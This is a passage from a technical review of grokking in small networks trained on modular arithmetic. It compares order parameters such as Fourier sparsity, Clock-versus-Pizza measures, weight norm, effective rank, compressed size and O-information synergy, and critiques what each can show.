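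### Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that do separate the algorithms. One is gradient symmetricity. For a pair $(a,b)$ and a candidate $c$, they found the direction in which a small change to the embedding of $a$ raises the logit of $c$ fastest, did the same for $b$, and took the cosine of the angle between the two directions. They averaged this cosine over 100 random triples $(a,b,c)$.

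In a Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the directions are identical and their cosine is 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. For a single frequency, the directions are at the angles $w(c-b)$ and $w(c-a)$, so their cosine is $\cos(w(a-b))$. This cosine is −0.999 for $a = 30$ and $b = 4$ at frequency 17, and it averages to about zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of right answers. Let $L_{a,b}$ be the logit that the network gives to the right answer for $(a,b)$. Then

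$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ among pairs with } b-a=d}{\text{standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ over all pairs}}.$$

$q$ is 0 if $L_{a,b}$ depends only on the difference between the inputs, as in a Pizza, and close to 1 if $L_{a,b}$ doesn't depend on the difference at all.

| | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Circularity of the embedding | 99.8% | 99.8% |
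| Gradient symmetricity | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

Circularity is a sparsity score that measures how close the four main directions of the embedding are to single waves. It is the same for both networks.

Zhong and colleagues use distance irrelevance ($q$) to identify Pizzas and gradient symmetricity to rule out Clocks. An ideal Clock gives every right answer the same logit, so both standard deviations in $q$ would be zero and the ratio undefined. The value of 0.85 comes from imperfections in a real network, which varied with $a+b$ instead of $a-b$. A high $q$ is therefore evidence against a Pizza, but it doesn't prove that the network is a Clock.

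### Attention rate and width

"The Clock and the Pizza" varies an attention rate $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 to see when each algorithm forms. The attention weights are constant at $\alpha = 0$, fully learned at $\alpha = 1$, and a weighted average of the two in between. At a width of 128, networks with a low attention rate mostly learned the Pizza and networks with a high rate mostly learned the Clock. Across widths from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they mostly learned the Clock. The paper suggests that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. A network of width 1,024 with fully learned attention learned a Pizza after several tries.

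"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the change between algorithms a sharp phase transition. The change appears across finished networks as a control parameter varies. Every network plotted had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy couldn't have revealed it. But the paper draws the boundary by fitting a classifier to scattered runs, and it suggests that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. It doesn't check whether the boundary narrows as the task grows, so the change could equally be a crossover.

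Many networks fitted neither description. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings (a circularity of at least 99.5%). With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others had embeddings arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve. A low sparsity score in the embedding therefore does not prove that a network has failed to generalise.

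### Are they really two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one member. The networks can't do exactly this with a prime such as 59, because it has no smaller factors to divide by.

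McCracken and colleagues replace the exact sets with approximate ones. At frequency 3, adding or subtracting 20 moves a number to a neighbour on the circle, because $3 \times 20 = 60$, which is 1 modulo 59. The neighbours of 34 are therefore 14 and 54, the two closest wrong answers in the Pizza example. At frequency 17 the step is 7, and the neighbours of 34 are 27 and 41. A neuron with one frequency is active on a stretch of neighbouring numbers, and combining stretches from several frequencies leaves the one answer they all share.

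They also derive how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network adds up $m$ cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives $m > 3.9$, so four frequencies are enough. Doubling the modulus adds only about 0.6 to the bound.

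The evidence for the shared scheme is partly a proof, which covers neurons that each respond to a single wave, and partly measurement. McCracken and colleagues compared neurons from a Clock, a Pizza and a plain network without attention, and found that the neurons' inputs looked alike once the numbers were reordered by step size. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

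This is good evidence that the networks share more than a basis. But the scheme doesn't specify the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so it doesn't predict which pairs a Pizza network gets wrong when it loses a circle. The formula behind the bound is a sum of Clock cosines without that factor. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to cover. Either way, a sparsity score can at most detect the shared scheme.

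### Subtraction, multiplication and random embeddings

Modular subtraction only changes a sign in the trigonometry used for addition, so it seems to need nothing new. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers modulo 97 on 30% of the pairs and found similar sparse embeddings for addition and subtraction. They then split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a residual.

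| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Key frequencies only | 0.00000005 | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residual | 0.0000001 | 0.000005 |

For addition, the key frequencies are sufficient and the rest is slightly harmful. For subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies greatly raises the loss, to 0.71, though this is still far better than the 4.6 of uniform guessing. Furuta and colleagues also found "dependent" frequencies in subtraction, which are too weak to count as key but whose removal raises the restricted loss. Most of the increase, though, comes from removing the residual. The network has generalised, but a restricted loss of 0.71 would suggest an unfinished solution because the measure discards something the network uses.

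In new networks, a frozen embedding from a network trained on addition sped up the learning of subtraction, and vice versa, which might suggest that the two tasks share a basis. The frozen remainder of an addition network could not be used to learn subtraction, but neither could the frozen remainder of a subtraction network, so this failure isn't good evidence that the tasks use different algorithms.

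Networks trained on multiplication generalise while using all frequencies about equally, so a count of strong frequencies never falls. Relabelling the numbers by their logarithms, as described above, makes the waves visible again, but one has to know to do this. The result also depends on which weights one examines. When Furuta and colleagues froze the embedding at random values, the networks still grokked, but the waves formed in the output weights and the embedding had no sparsity.

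### Wave shapes and phases

The waves that work best for a network don't always have a single frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* finds that ReLU neurons learn input weights close to square waves. A square wave contains its main frequency plus weaker waves at odd multiples of it, so if a pure cosine has an IPR of 1, an ideal square wave has an IPR of 2/3.

Yet square waves work better for these neurons. In hand-built networks with 128 neurons, square input waves gave an accuracy of 80% and cosines gave 75%. With neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's network, cosines gave 99.97% and square waves gave 98.6%, so the ideal IPR depends on the type of neuron.

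Sparsity scores also miss the phases. In the study, a neuron's score is the size of its strongest wave divided by the average size of all its waves. Random weights score 2 to 3, and neurons in finished networks mostly score above 7.5. When training accuracy first reached 99%, test accuracy was 0%, the average score was 2.6 and no neuron scored above 7.5. But an idealised network built from each neuron's strongest frequency and its phases got 85% of the test pairs right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, so the procedure alone doesn't create the answer. Restoring the learned amplitudes and biases lowered the idealised network's accuracy from 85% to 55%. The information about frequencies and phases was therefore present while the sparsity score was still at its random level, even though the network couldn't yet use it.

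Networks whose neurons use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, show the opposite case. They reached 99.6% test accuracy and match the other networks in sparsity, with 251 of 256 neurons passing the threshold. But their output phases can differ from the sum of the input phases by half a turn, and the idealised network that works for four other types of neuron scores 0.8% with tanh.

### How many neurons and weights carry the solution

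Two networks can use the same basis and algorithm but differ in sparsity. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the pairs modulo 113, and controlled the delay by scaling the initial weights by a constant. Large initial weights led to grokking. With small ones, training and test accuracy rose almost together, which they call steady learning. The average IPR was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning. Under their definition a pure wave has an IPR of 1/2, so neurons in both cases mostly used one frequency.

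They then set a growing share of the weights to zero, smallest first, and measured how well accuracy held up. Some steadily trained networks were up to five times as compressible as the grokked ones. This advantage vanished when they raised the number of examples per training step from 64 to 200, so it was not a general property of steady learning. In the most extreme case, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5%. The average IPR of those networks was almost ten times lower, which they took as a sign that the Fourier representation was breaking down. Unused neurons could also lower this average.

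Their second task was to classify images of a magnet's atomic spins as ordered or disordered. Grokked and steadily trained networks both learned to compute the magnet's energy. During the plateau, the correlation between neurons and energy stayed roughly constant, whereas in modular addition the IPR rose throughout. So the final features do not grow gradually during the plateau in every case of grokking.

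*Grokking Can Be Steered* changes the learning rule while keeping the data and the initial weights the same. It measures how evenly outgoing weights are spread across neurons using the participation ratio, which is the square of the average size of a neuron's outgoing weights divided by the average of the squared sizes. The ratio is 1 if all $n$ neurons have equally large outgoing weights and $1/n$ if only one neuron has any. Under standard training, it fell from 0.997 when the network had fitted its training data to between 0.59 and 0.67 when test accuracy reached 95%. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the networks also generalised, but the ratio ended at 0.99. Their test accuracy was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% under standard training. The fall in the ratio is evidently an effect of the standard learning rule and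 not a requirement for generalising, so the ratio is not a reliable order parameter for grokking when the learning rule changes.

The choice of learning rule also determined whether a network grokked, but it didn't select between the Clock and the Pizza. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every rule that grokked, so none of these networks was a Pizza. Equalising the learning signals made individual neurons sparser, but the layer as a whole relied on more frequencies. The average share of a neuron's input power at its strongest frequency rose from 67% to 88%, while accuracy with only the layer's six strongest frequencies kept fell from 86% to 69%. Sparsity scores for single neurons and for the whole layer would therefore disagree about whether the equalised network was more structured.

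### One number for whether, others for which

Order parameters for modular addition should show whether a network has periodic structure and, if so, which kind. A concentration measure such as the IPR is a reasonable test for periodic structure if it suits the operation and the type of neuron, and if deleting the waves it picks out ruins the network's accuracy. Other measures are needed to tell the structures apart. Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity distinguish Pizzas from Clocks, a phase measure tests whether the waves add up at the right answer, and the participation ratio measures how many neurons contribute to the result.

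The second group of measures is meaningful only alongside the first, because a lookup table whose logits are unrelated to $a-b$ would have a distance irrelevance near 1, as a Clock does. The measures can also change separately. Raising the attention rate changes the algorithm while accuracy and circularity stay near 100%. In one training run with full attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern appear early and gradually dissolve, so sparsity can rise smoothly even while the network changes from one way of adding to another.

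## Weight norm and representation rank during training

Fourier measures are useful only if researchers already know that the solution consists of waves. For any network and any task, they can compute the size of the weights (the norm) or the number of directions the weights use (the rank). The weight norm doesn't change in the same way every time a network groks, so it isn't a general order parameter. Rank comes closer to being one, but it often keeps falling long after test accuracy has risen.

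### Where the weight norm falls, rises or lags

The weight norm is usually the square root of the sum of all squared weights. With weight decay, it typically falls during the plateau between memorisation and generalisation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracks it in 20 training configurations, 14 of which had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm fell steadily during the plateau, to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation by the grokking step. The norm at memorisation did not predict the grokking step (the rank correlation was 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner.

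The paper conjectures that grokking happens when this ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5. Its data fit the conjecture only loosely, because about a quarter of the runs generalised with a ratio of 0.54 or more.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) give a theoretical reason for the slow fall in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They prove that training with a very small weight decay $\lambda$ has two phases. The weights first move quickly to a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, almost as if there were no weight decay. Then, after a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along the set of such points towards a smaller norm. Musat (2025) similarly describes training after memorisation as minimising the norm while keeping the training loss at zero, in *The Geometry of Grokking*.

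The loss gradient slows the fall in weight norm. When weight decay shrinks the weights of a network that has memorised its answers, the logits shrink too. This raises the training loss, and the loss gradient then enlarges the weights again. In Nanda and colleagues' run, weight decay alone would have halved every weight in about 700 steps, but the plateau lasted for thousands.

Both theories describe the drift in terms of the training loss alone, so they give no reason to expect a different drift in a network with too few training pairs to learn the rule. All 14 runs generalised, so they can't show whether the norm also falls without grokking.

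Without weight decay, the norm can rise throughout training. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) shows this for a two-layer network that grokked modular arithmetic, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) shows it for addition and subtraction. The norm can also rise at first under strong weight decay, as in the network of He and colleagues, whose weights were still growing when the test loss fell. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites experiments by Golechha in which networks grokked on handwritten digits and film reviews while their norm increased. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) collects several such counterexamples and concludes that a falling norm is neither necessary for grokking nor a universal sign of it.

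In other runs, the norm seems to move only after grokking. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, trained transformers on multiplication modulo 97 from eight random starts and recorded when the norm dropped below 75% of its value at step 3,000. This happened 200 to 900 steps after test accuracy passed 95%, or 450 steps on average. Golwala concludes that the drop results from grokking.

But this method dates the fall in the norm to when it reaches 25%, which is later than when it begins. Even if nothing opposed it, Golwala's weight decay would need about 290 steps to shrink the weights by 25%. The baseline also excludes any shrinking before step 3,000, and these networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. In a single run on a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, the norm passed the same threshold 12,600 steps before grokking.

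### Why the weight norm is a weak order parameter

A weight-norm cut-off that separates memorising from generalising networks in runs where the norm falls will be misleading in runs where it rises. Comparing final norms doesn't solve the problem, because networks that generalise can end with very different norms. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition. One grokked with 30% of the pairs and strong weight decay, while another generalised with 90% of the pairs and no weight decay, and had a much higher norm.

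The weight norm can even change while the network computes the same function. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights into a hidden layer and halving the weights out of it leaves every output the same. If each set of weights started with a norm of 10, their combined norm would rise from 14.1 to 20.6.

A small norm also doesn't guarantee generalisation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that networks learning addition modulo 97 grok only within a narrow range of weight decay, and that either too much or too little prevents generalisation.

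The norm may still affect how long the plateau lasts. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that a smaller norm might allow the network to generalise, or that a general solution might instead allow weight decay to shrink the weights without harming accuracy. They attribute much of the norm's influence to the effective learning rate, which for optimisers such as Adam is the learning rate divided by the norm. If the norm falls from 40 to 20 at a fixed learning rate, the proportional change in the weights at each step doubles.

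In their transformers without normalisation layers, this ratio mattered more than the norm itself, and networks could grok even when the norm was kept roughly constant. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* gives the norm a more direct role, based on experiments that hold it fixed. On either account, the norm could affect how quickly a network groks without indicating how far it has progressed.

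### Effective rank and spectral entropy

A matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns can carry information along up to 128 independent directions. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a singular value, $\sigma_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a trained network hardly any are exactly zero, so the rank can stay at its maximum even if a few directions account for nearly all of the matrix's effect.

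Effective rank takes the strengths into account. First, turn the singular values into shares that add up to 1, then compute the entropy $H$ of those shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The effective rank is $e^H$. Dividing $H$ by its largest possible value, $\ln d$ for $d$ directions, gives the spectral entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network uses five key frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, and all ten directions are equally strong. In a space of 128 dimensions, ten of the shares are 1/10 and the other 118 are zero. The entropy is $\ln 10$, so the effective rank is 10 and the spectral entropy is $\ln 10/\ln 128$, or about 0.47.

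Papers define these terms differently. Some compute the shares from the singular values without squaring them. Yunis and colleagues do this. They also call the entropy itself "effective rank" and divide it by the number of singular values instead of the logarithm of that number. Their version would give the example above a value of 0.018, out of a maximum of 0.038.

The choice matters most when a matrix has many weak directions. If the 118 unused directions in the example had a strength of 0.1 instead of zero, with the ten main directions at 1, the common measures would give very different results:

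| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values not squared | 76 |
| Effective rank, singular values squared | 18 |
| Participation ratio, $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum\sigma_i^4$ | 12 |
| Stable rank, $\sum\sigma_i^2 / \sigma_{\max}^2$ | 11 |

If weight decay gradually removed those weak directions, the first measure would fall a lot and the last would barely change. Two papers using different measures could therefore report that the same network's rank fell at different times.

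### The rank of weights and the rank of activations

Hidden activations are the vectors that a network computes for particular inputs. Their effective rank is calculated from their covariance matrix over many inputs, with the variance along each direction in place of $\sigma_i^2$. It measures how many directions the activations actually vary in, whereas the rank of a weight matrix measures how many directions the matrix could transmit.

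The rank of a weight matrix and the rank of the representations can differ considerably. A matrix may be able to transmit directions that never occur in its inputs, and ReLU neurons can spread a few input directions over many output directions. The two ranks are nearly equal in the embedding, because each of its rows is the vector for one number, so its weights are also the network's first representation of the inputs.

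Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, measured the participation ratio of hidden activations in networks learning modular addition. In the deepest hidden layer, the ratio fell below half its starting value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, and the networks didn't grok until 250,000 to 500,000 steps. Yet Kazanskii also says the ratio stayed high for most of training and then collapsed in a few abrupt changes near the grokking step. Both can be right only if the ratio fell more than once or partly recovered in between, so the halving point evidently doesn't mark the end of the change.

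*Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2022) uses a different notion of dimension. A circle spans two directions, but one number locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The paper estimates the intrinsic dimension of activations by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For evenly spread points in $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is $2^{1/d}$, so the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension but only 7% farther in ten.

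One study trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division with different amounts of data and weight decay. When a network grokked, the intrinsic dimension of its last-layer activations dropped suddenly as validation accuracy, measured on pairs outside the training set, rose. The lowest dimension reached averaged 8.5 in networks that grokked and 16.2 in networks that had not grokked within 40,000 steps. In slow runs, the dimension first rose briefly as the network began to grok.

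This is a clearer separation than the weight norm provides, and the change is abrupt. But a low intrinsic dimension is not enough to show that a network has generalised. Brown and colleagues also trained image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly, and in these, very strong regularisation kept lowering the intrinsic dimension even as validation accuracy got worse.

### Does low rank arrive together with generalisation?

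Yunis and colleagues tracked the singular values of every weight matrix in a transformer, largely using the setup of Nanda and colleagues. When they trained the network on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1, the sudden drop in validation loss coincided with what they call the onset of low-rank behaviour. Without weight decay, the network neither grokked nor developed low-rank weights. When trained on 90% of the pairs without weight decay, it generalised and had a low effective rank from early on.

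Both generalising networks had low-rank weights although their norms were very different, so rank is more consistent than the norm. In a separate experiment on images, the inner layers had low rank in networks trained on correct labels and much higher rank in networks that had to memorise random labels.

However, rank can fall without a jump in performance. Yunis and colleagues also saw effective rank decline in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, none of which switched suddenly from memorising to generalising. They also caution that high-rank solutions might generalise too. Gromov's solution for addition modulo 97 generalises at almost full rank, because it uses all 48 frequencies equally, which gives its first layer 96 equally strong directions for each input, out of a possible 97.

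### Compressed description length

Low rank is only one way for a network to be simple. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that would capture any kind of simplicity. In principle, this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the network's weights. No algorithm can compute it, but the size of a compressed file of the weights gives an upper limit.

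Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because most of their digits are noise left over from initialisation and training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network first:

1. Keep only the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, where this saves space.
2. Round the remaining numbers to a grid.
3. Reject the simplified network if its training loss differs from the original by more than a set tolerance.
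4. Compress what is left with bzip2, a standard compression program.

They repeated this with different cut-offs and grid spacings and kept the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods.

The experiments used small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks that grokked, compressed size rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size mostly stayed high. The effective rank of the regularised networks also fell during generalisation, while unregularised networks stayed near full rank.

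DeMoss and colleagues call this rise and fall a complexity phase transition. However, they trained the networks in their main plots with a penalty on spectral entropy, as well as noise and weight decay. The penalty directly rewards low-rank weights, which makes the fall less surprising. The pattern also depends on the compression method. When they only rounded the weights, they could not see it in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay. With bzip2 alone, the curve was nearly flat.

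The compressed size first rises and then falls, so the same value can occur before memorisation and during generalisation. Training accuracy is needed to tell the two apart. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses another complexity measure, the linear mapping number, which roughly counts how many different linear functions the network applies across its inputs. This number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, so at least one measure of simplicity changes gradually while test accuracy is still low. On one task, the exclusive-or of five-digit binary numbers, it rose briefly after generalisation and then fell again.

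### Embedding rank after the grokking step

If rank is still changing when test accuracy rises, its value at that moment doesn't describe the finished network. To test whether this happens, Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained small networks for 200,000 steps, long past grokking. The main experiments trained a two-layer MLP on addition and multiplication modulo 59, with six random starts per setting. Truong varied the speed of grokking by holding the weight norm at a different level in each setting, and also trained networks with ordinary weight decay. The grokking step was the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%.

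| Setting | Embedding rank at grokking | Embedding rank much later |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, fixed norm, fastest to grok | about 50 | about 7 |
| Addition, fixed norm, slowest to grok | about 10 | about 4 |
| Addition, ordinary weight decay | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, ordinary weight decay | 35 | 18 |
| Parity (whether a count is odd or even), ordinary weight decay | 23 | 3 |

The embedding has one vector for each of 59 numbers, so its effective rank can't exceed 59. A random matrix of that shape would have an effective rank of about 47. The fastest networks therefore passed 90% test accuracy with embeddings spread across directions as evenly as a random matrix. A final effective rank of 7 is roughly what is needed to represent three or four frequencies.

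Truong reports that, at a fixed norm, the rank at the transition is 3 to 5 times the final rank, with a median of 3.3, though the rounded figures for the fastest and slowest settings imply ratios of about 7 and 2.5. The participation ratio and stable rank were also higher at the transition than at the end, but the difference was smaller for stable rank.

Measuring rank only at the grokking step can also miss a difference between networks. At the lowest fixed norm, the embedding's rank was 46 at that step and still about 42 after long training. At the next norm up, it fell from 48 to about 12. The first network's test accuracy levelled off near 99% without reaching 100%, so a network could generalise almost completely without compressing its embedding.

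To measure the delay, Truong counted compression as complete once the rank had fallen 90% of the way from its value at grokking to its final level. In the MLP, this came a median of 18,000 steps after grokking for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. Lowering the threshold to 80% shortens the median delays to 11,500 and 10,500 steps, and raising it to 95% lengthens them to about 25,000.

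In a one-layer transformer without normalisation, trained until its rank had settled, the rank at grokking was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final rank. The median delay was about 27,000 steps, or 0.63 of the time to grok. These networks were less reliable, with 16 of the 21 fixed-norm runs and 14 of the 18 runs with ordinary weight decay reaching 90% test accuracy.

Compression after grokking also occurs in attention weights and on tasks other than arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) studies networks trained on nested brackets and on translating commands into actions. The gap between the largest and second-largest singular values of the attention weights was small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards.

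### LayerNorm and the timing of compression

Truong then asked what determines how much compression comes after grokking, using networks with ordinary weight decay. One transformer had no normalisation. Another was identical except for LayerNorm, an operation that shifts and rescales each hidden vector to a standard mean and spread. For each network, Truong computed the share of the total fall in embedding rank that was complete at the grokking step:

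$$\text{share before grokking} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}}.$$

The share of the total drop in representation rank that had occurred by the time of grokking was 0.87 without LayerNorm, 0.25 with it, and 0.66 for the MLP. For example, if the rank fell from 45 to 5 over the whole run, it would be about 10 at grokking without LayerNorm and 35 with it.

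Truong presents the delay as a correction to Yunis and colleagues' claim that rank becomes low as validation loss falls. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because Yunis and colleagues recorded when low rank began, while Truong recorded when compression in one matrix was nearly complete. Yunis and colleagues' network was also closest to Truong's transformer without LayerNorm, in which most of the compression came before grokking.

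The relation between rank and weight norm also depends on LayerNorm. After grokking, the norm rose while the rank fell in the transformer with LayerNorm, but the two tended to move in the same direction in the transformer without it. This is another reason not to substitute one for the other.

It is unclear why LayerNorm delays compression. Truong suspected that LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the scale of the embedding, and set the criteria for judging this explanation before testing it. The test ruled it out, because a transformer that only rescaled its embedding vectors still completed 90% of its compression before grokking.

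The LayerNorm comparison used few random starts and at most 60,000 steps, so the direction of its result is more trustworthy than the exact shares. The final rank can also be misleading if training stops too early. In some MLP runs with weak weight decay, the embedding stayed at a rank of about 22 for a while after grokking, then collapsed again to about 4 as the weight norm roughly doubled.

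## Synergy between neurons as a measure of the transition

Weight norm and rank don't capture how a network's neurons share information. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured this sharing with a method that doesn't require knowing the algorithm the network learns. They concluded that grokking comes from neurons starting to work together. Their measure changes before test accuracy rises, but it goes up and down more than once, which makes it a poor order parameter.

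### Redundancy, synergy and O-information

Information is redundant when several neurons each carry it, and synergistic when a group of neurons carries it together but no smaller part of the group does. For example, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two random bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one of these three bits gives no information about either of the others, but knowing two of them determines the third.

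Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, proposed O-information as a measure of the balance between redundancy and synergy. It uses entropy in bits, which is roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to find out a value. A random bit has an entropy of 1, and a random number from 0 to 96 has an entropy of $\log_2 97$, or about 6.6. For a group $Z$ of $n$ variables, the O-information is

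$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\right].$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the whole group, $H(Z_j)$ is the entropy of variable $j$ alone, and $H(Z_{-j})$ is the entropy of the group without variable $j$. If $\Omega$ is positive, redundancy outweighs synergy, and if it is negative, synergy outweighs redundancy. For two variables the terms always cancel to zero. For three bits, the calculation is short:

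| Group | Entropy of each bit | Entropy of each pair | Entropy of all three | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one random bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 3(1 − 1) = +1 |
| Two random bits and their XOR | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 3(1 − 2) = −1 |
| Three independent random bits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 3(1 − 2) = 0 |

The formula takes how much the variables constrain each other, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and subtracts the part of the joint entropy that at least two of them share. The result is 2 − 1 = 1 for the three copies and 1 − 2 = −1 for the XOR group.

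Variables can have an O-information of zero without being independent. Together, the six bits in the three copies and the XOR group have an O-information of zero, because the redundancy in the copies cancels the synergy in the XOR group. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in O-Information Estimation* that the measure can miss synergy entirely when redundancy outweighs it.

Modular addition is the same kind of relationship as XOR, with $p$ values instead of two. For random $a$ and $b$, the three numbers $a$, $b$ and $a+b \bmod 97$ have an O-information of −6.6 bits, the lowest possible for three variables with 97 values. But this is a property of the addition table, so it is the same whether a network has memorised the table or computes it. O-information can therefore be informative about grokking only if we measure it inside the network.

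### Five phases of training

Clauw and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 250 ReLU neurons on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using AdamW and five random starts per setting. There are far too many possible groups of neurons to check every one, so they merged neurons with similar outputs into ten clusters and treated each cluster as one variable. They then calculated the O-information of all 1,013 groups of two or more clusters.

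They took the highest value as the network's redundancy and the lowest, with its sign reversed, as its synergy. They also recorded how many clusters the most synergistic group contained. Finally, they rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1.

With a low weight decay of 0.1 (the paper gives 0.01 in one place), they divided training into five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Most synergistic group | Performance on test pairs |
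|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | low | high | | |
| Emergence | rises | falls | grows | loss peaks |
| Divergence | falls | falls | shrinks | small peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | rises quickly | rises quickly | grows | |
| Decoupling | falls | rises | | accuracy rises |

They interpret the first phase as neurons learning simple patterns separately. During emergence, the network starts to combine these patterns into a general solution, but at low weight decay it has too few useful features and doesn't succeed until delayed emergence. In the last phase, the network drops unnecessary interactions.

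With a weight decay of 2.0, the divergence and delayed emergence phases disappeared. Synergy rose to a higher peak, decoupling followed immediately, and the network generalised sooner and more abruptly. After the test loss settled, synergy and redundancy barely changed. Clauw and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay, multiplying its initial weights by 8 and holding their norm constant. This network also went straight to emergence, but redundancy dropped well before synergy rose.

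Synergy is worth taking seriously as a measure because it changes while test accuracy is still low, and because the sequence of phases changes with weight decay in a way that matches the length of the delay. The interpretations are more speculative, because Clauw and colleagues did not check what the clusters computed in any of the phases.

### Synergy does not separate two regimes

At low weight decay, synergy rises, falls, rises again and then drops as test accuracy improves. An intermediate value could come from any of these four phases, so we can't tell from it whether a network has generalised. Redundancy has a similar problem, since it is high at the start of training and rises again at the end.

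Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a similar reversal in a related measure. They trained a recurrent network to predict time series and measured how well a summary of the network's state predicted its own next value. They then subtracted how well each neuron predicted that value, summed over all neurons. The difference first fell, then rose to its maximum. They link the rise to grokking, but the network's prediction error fell steadily, without a plateau.

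A quantity can also reveal a transition by peaking, as a magnet's susceptibility does, and synergy might be better suited to this role. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that synergy dominates near phase transitions in other systems. But at low weight decay, the first synergy peak comes well before the network generalises. Clauw and colleagues also used only one modulus and one network width, so they could not show how the peak changes as the system grows. Without that comparison, their results could fit a first-order transition, a continuous transition or a crossover.

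The rescaling also removes information about the size of the change. If the lowest O-information went from −0.10 to −0.12 bits in one run and from −0.1 to −3 bits in another, both rescaled synergy curves would rise from 0 to 1.

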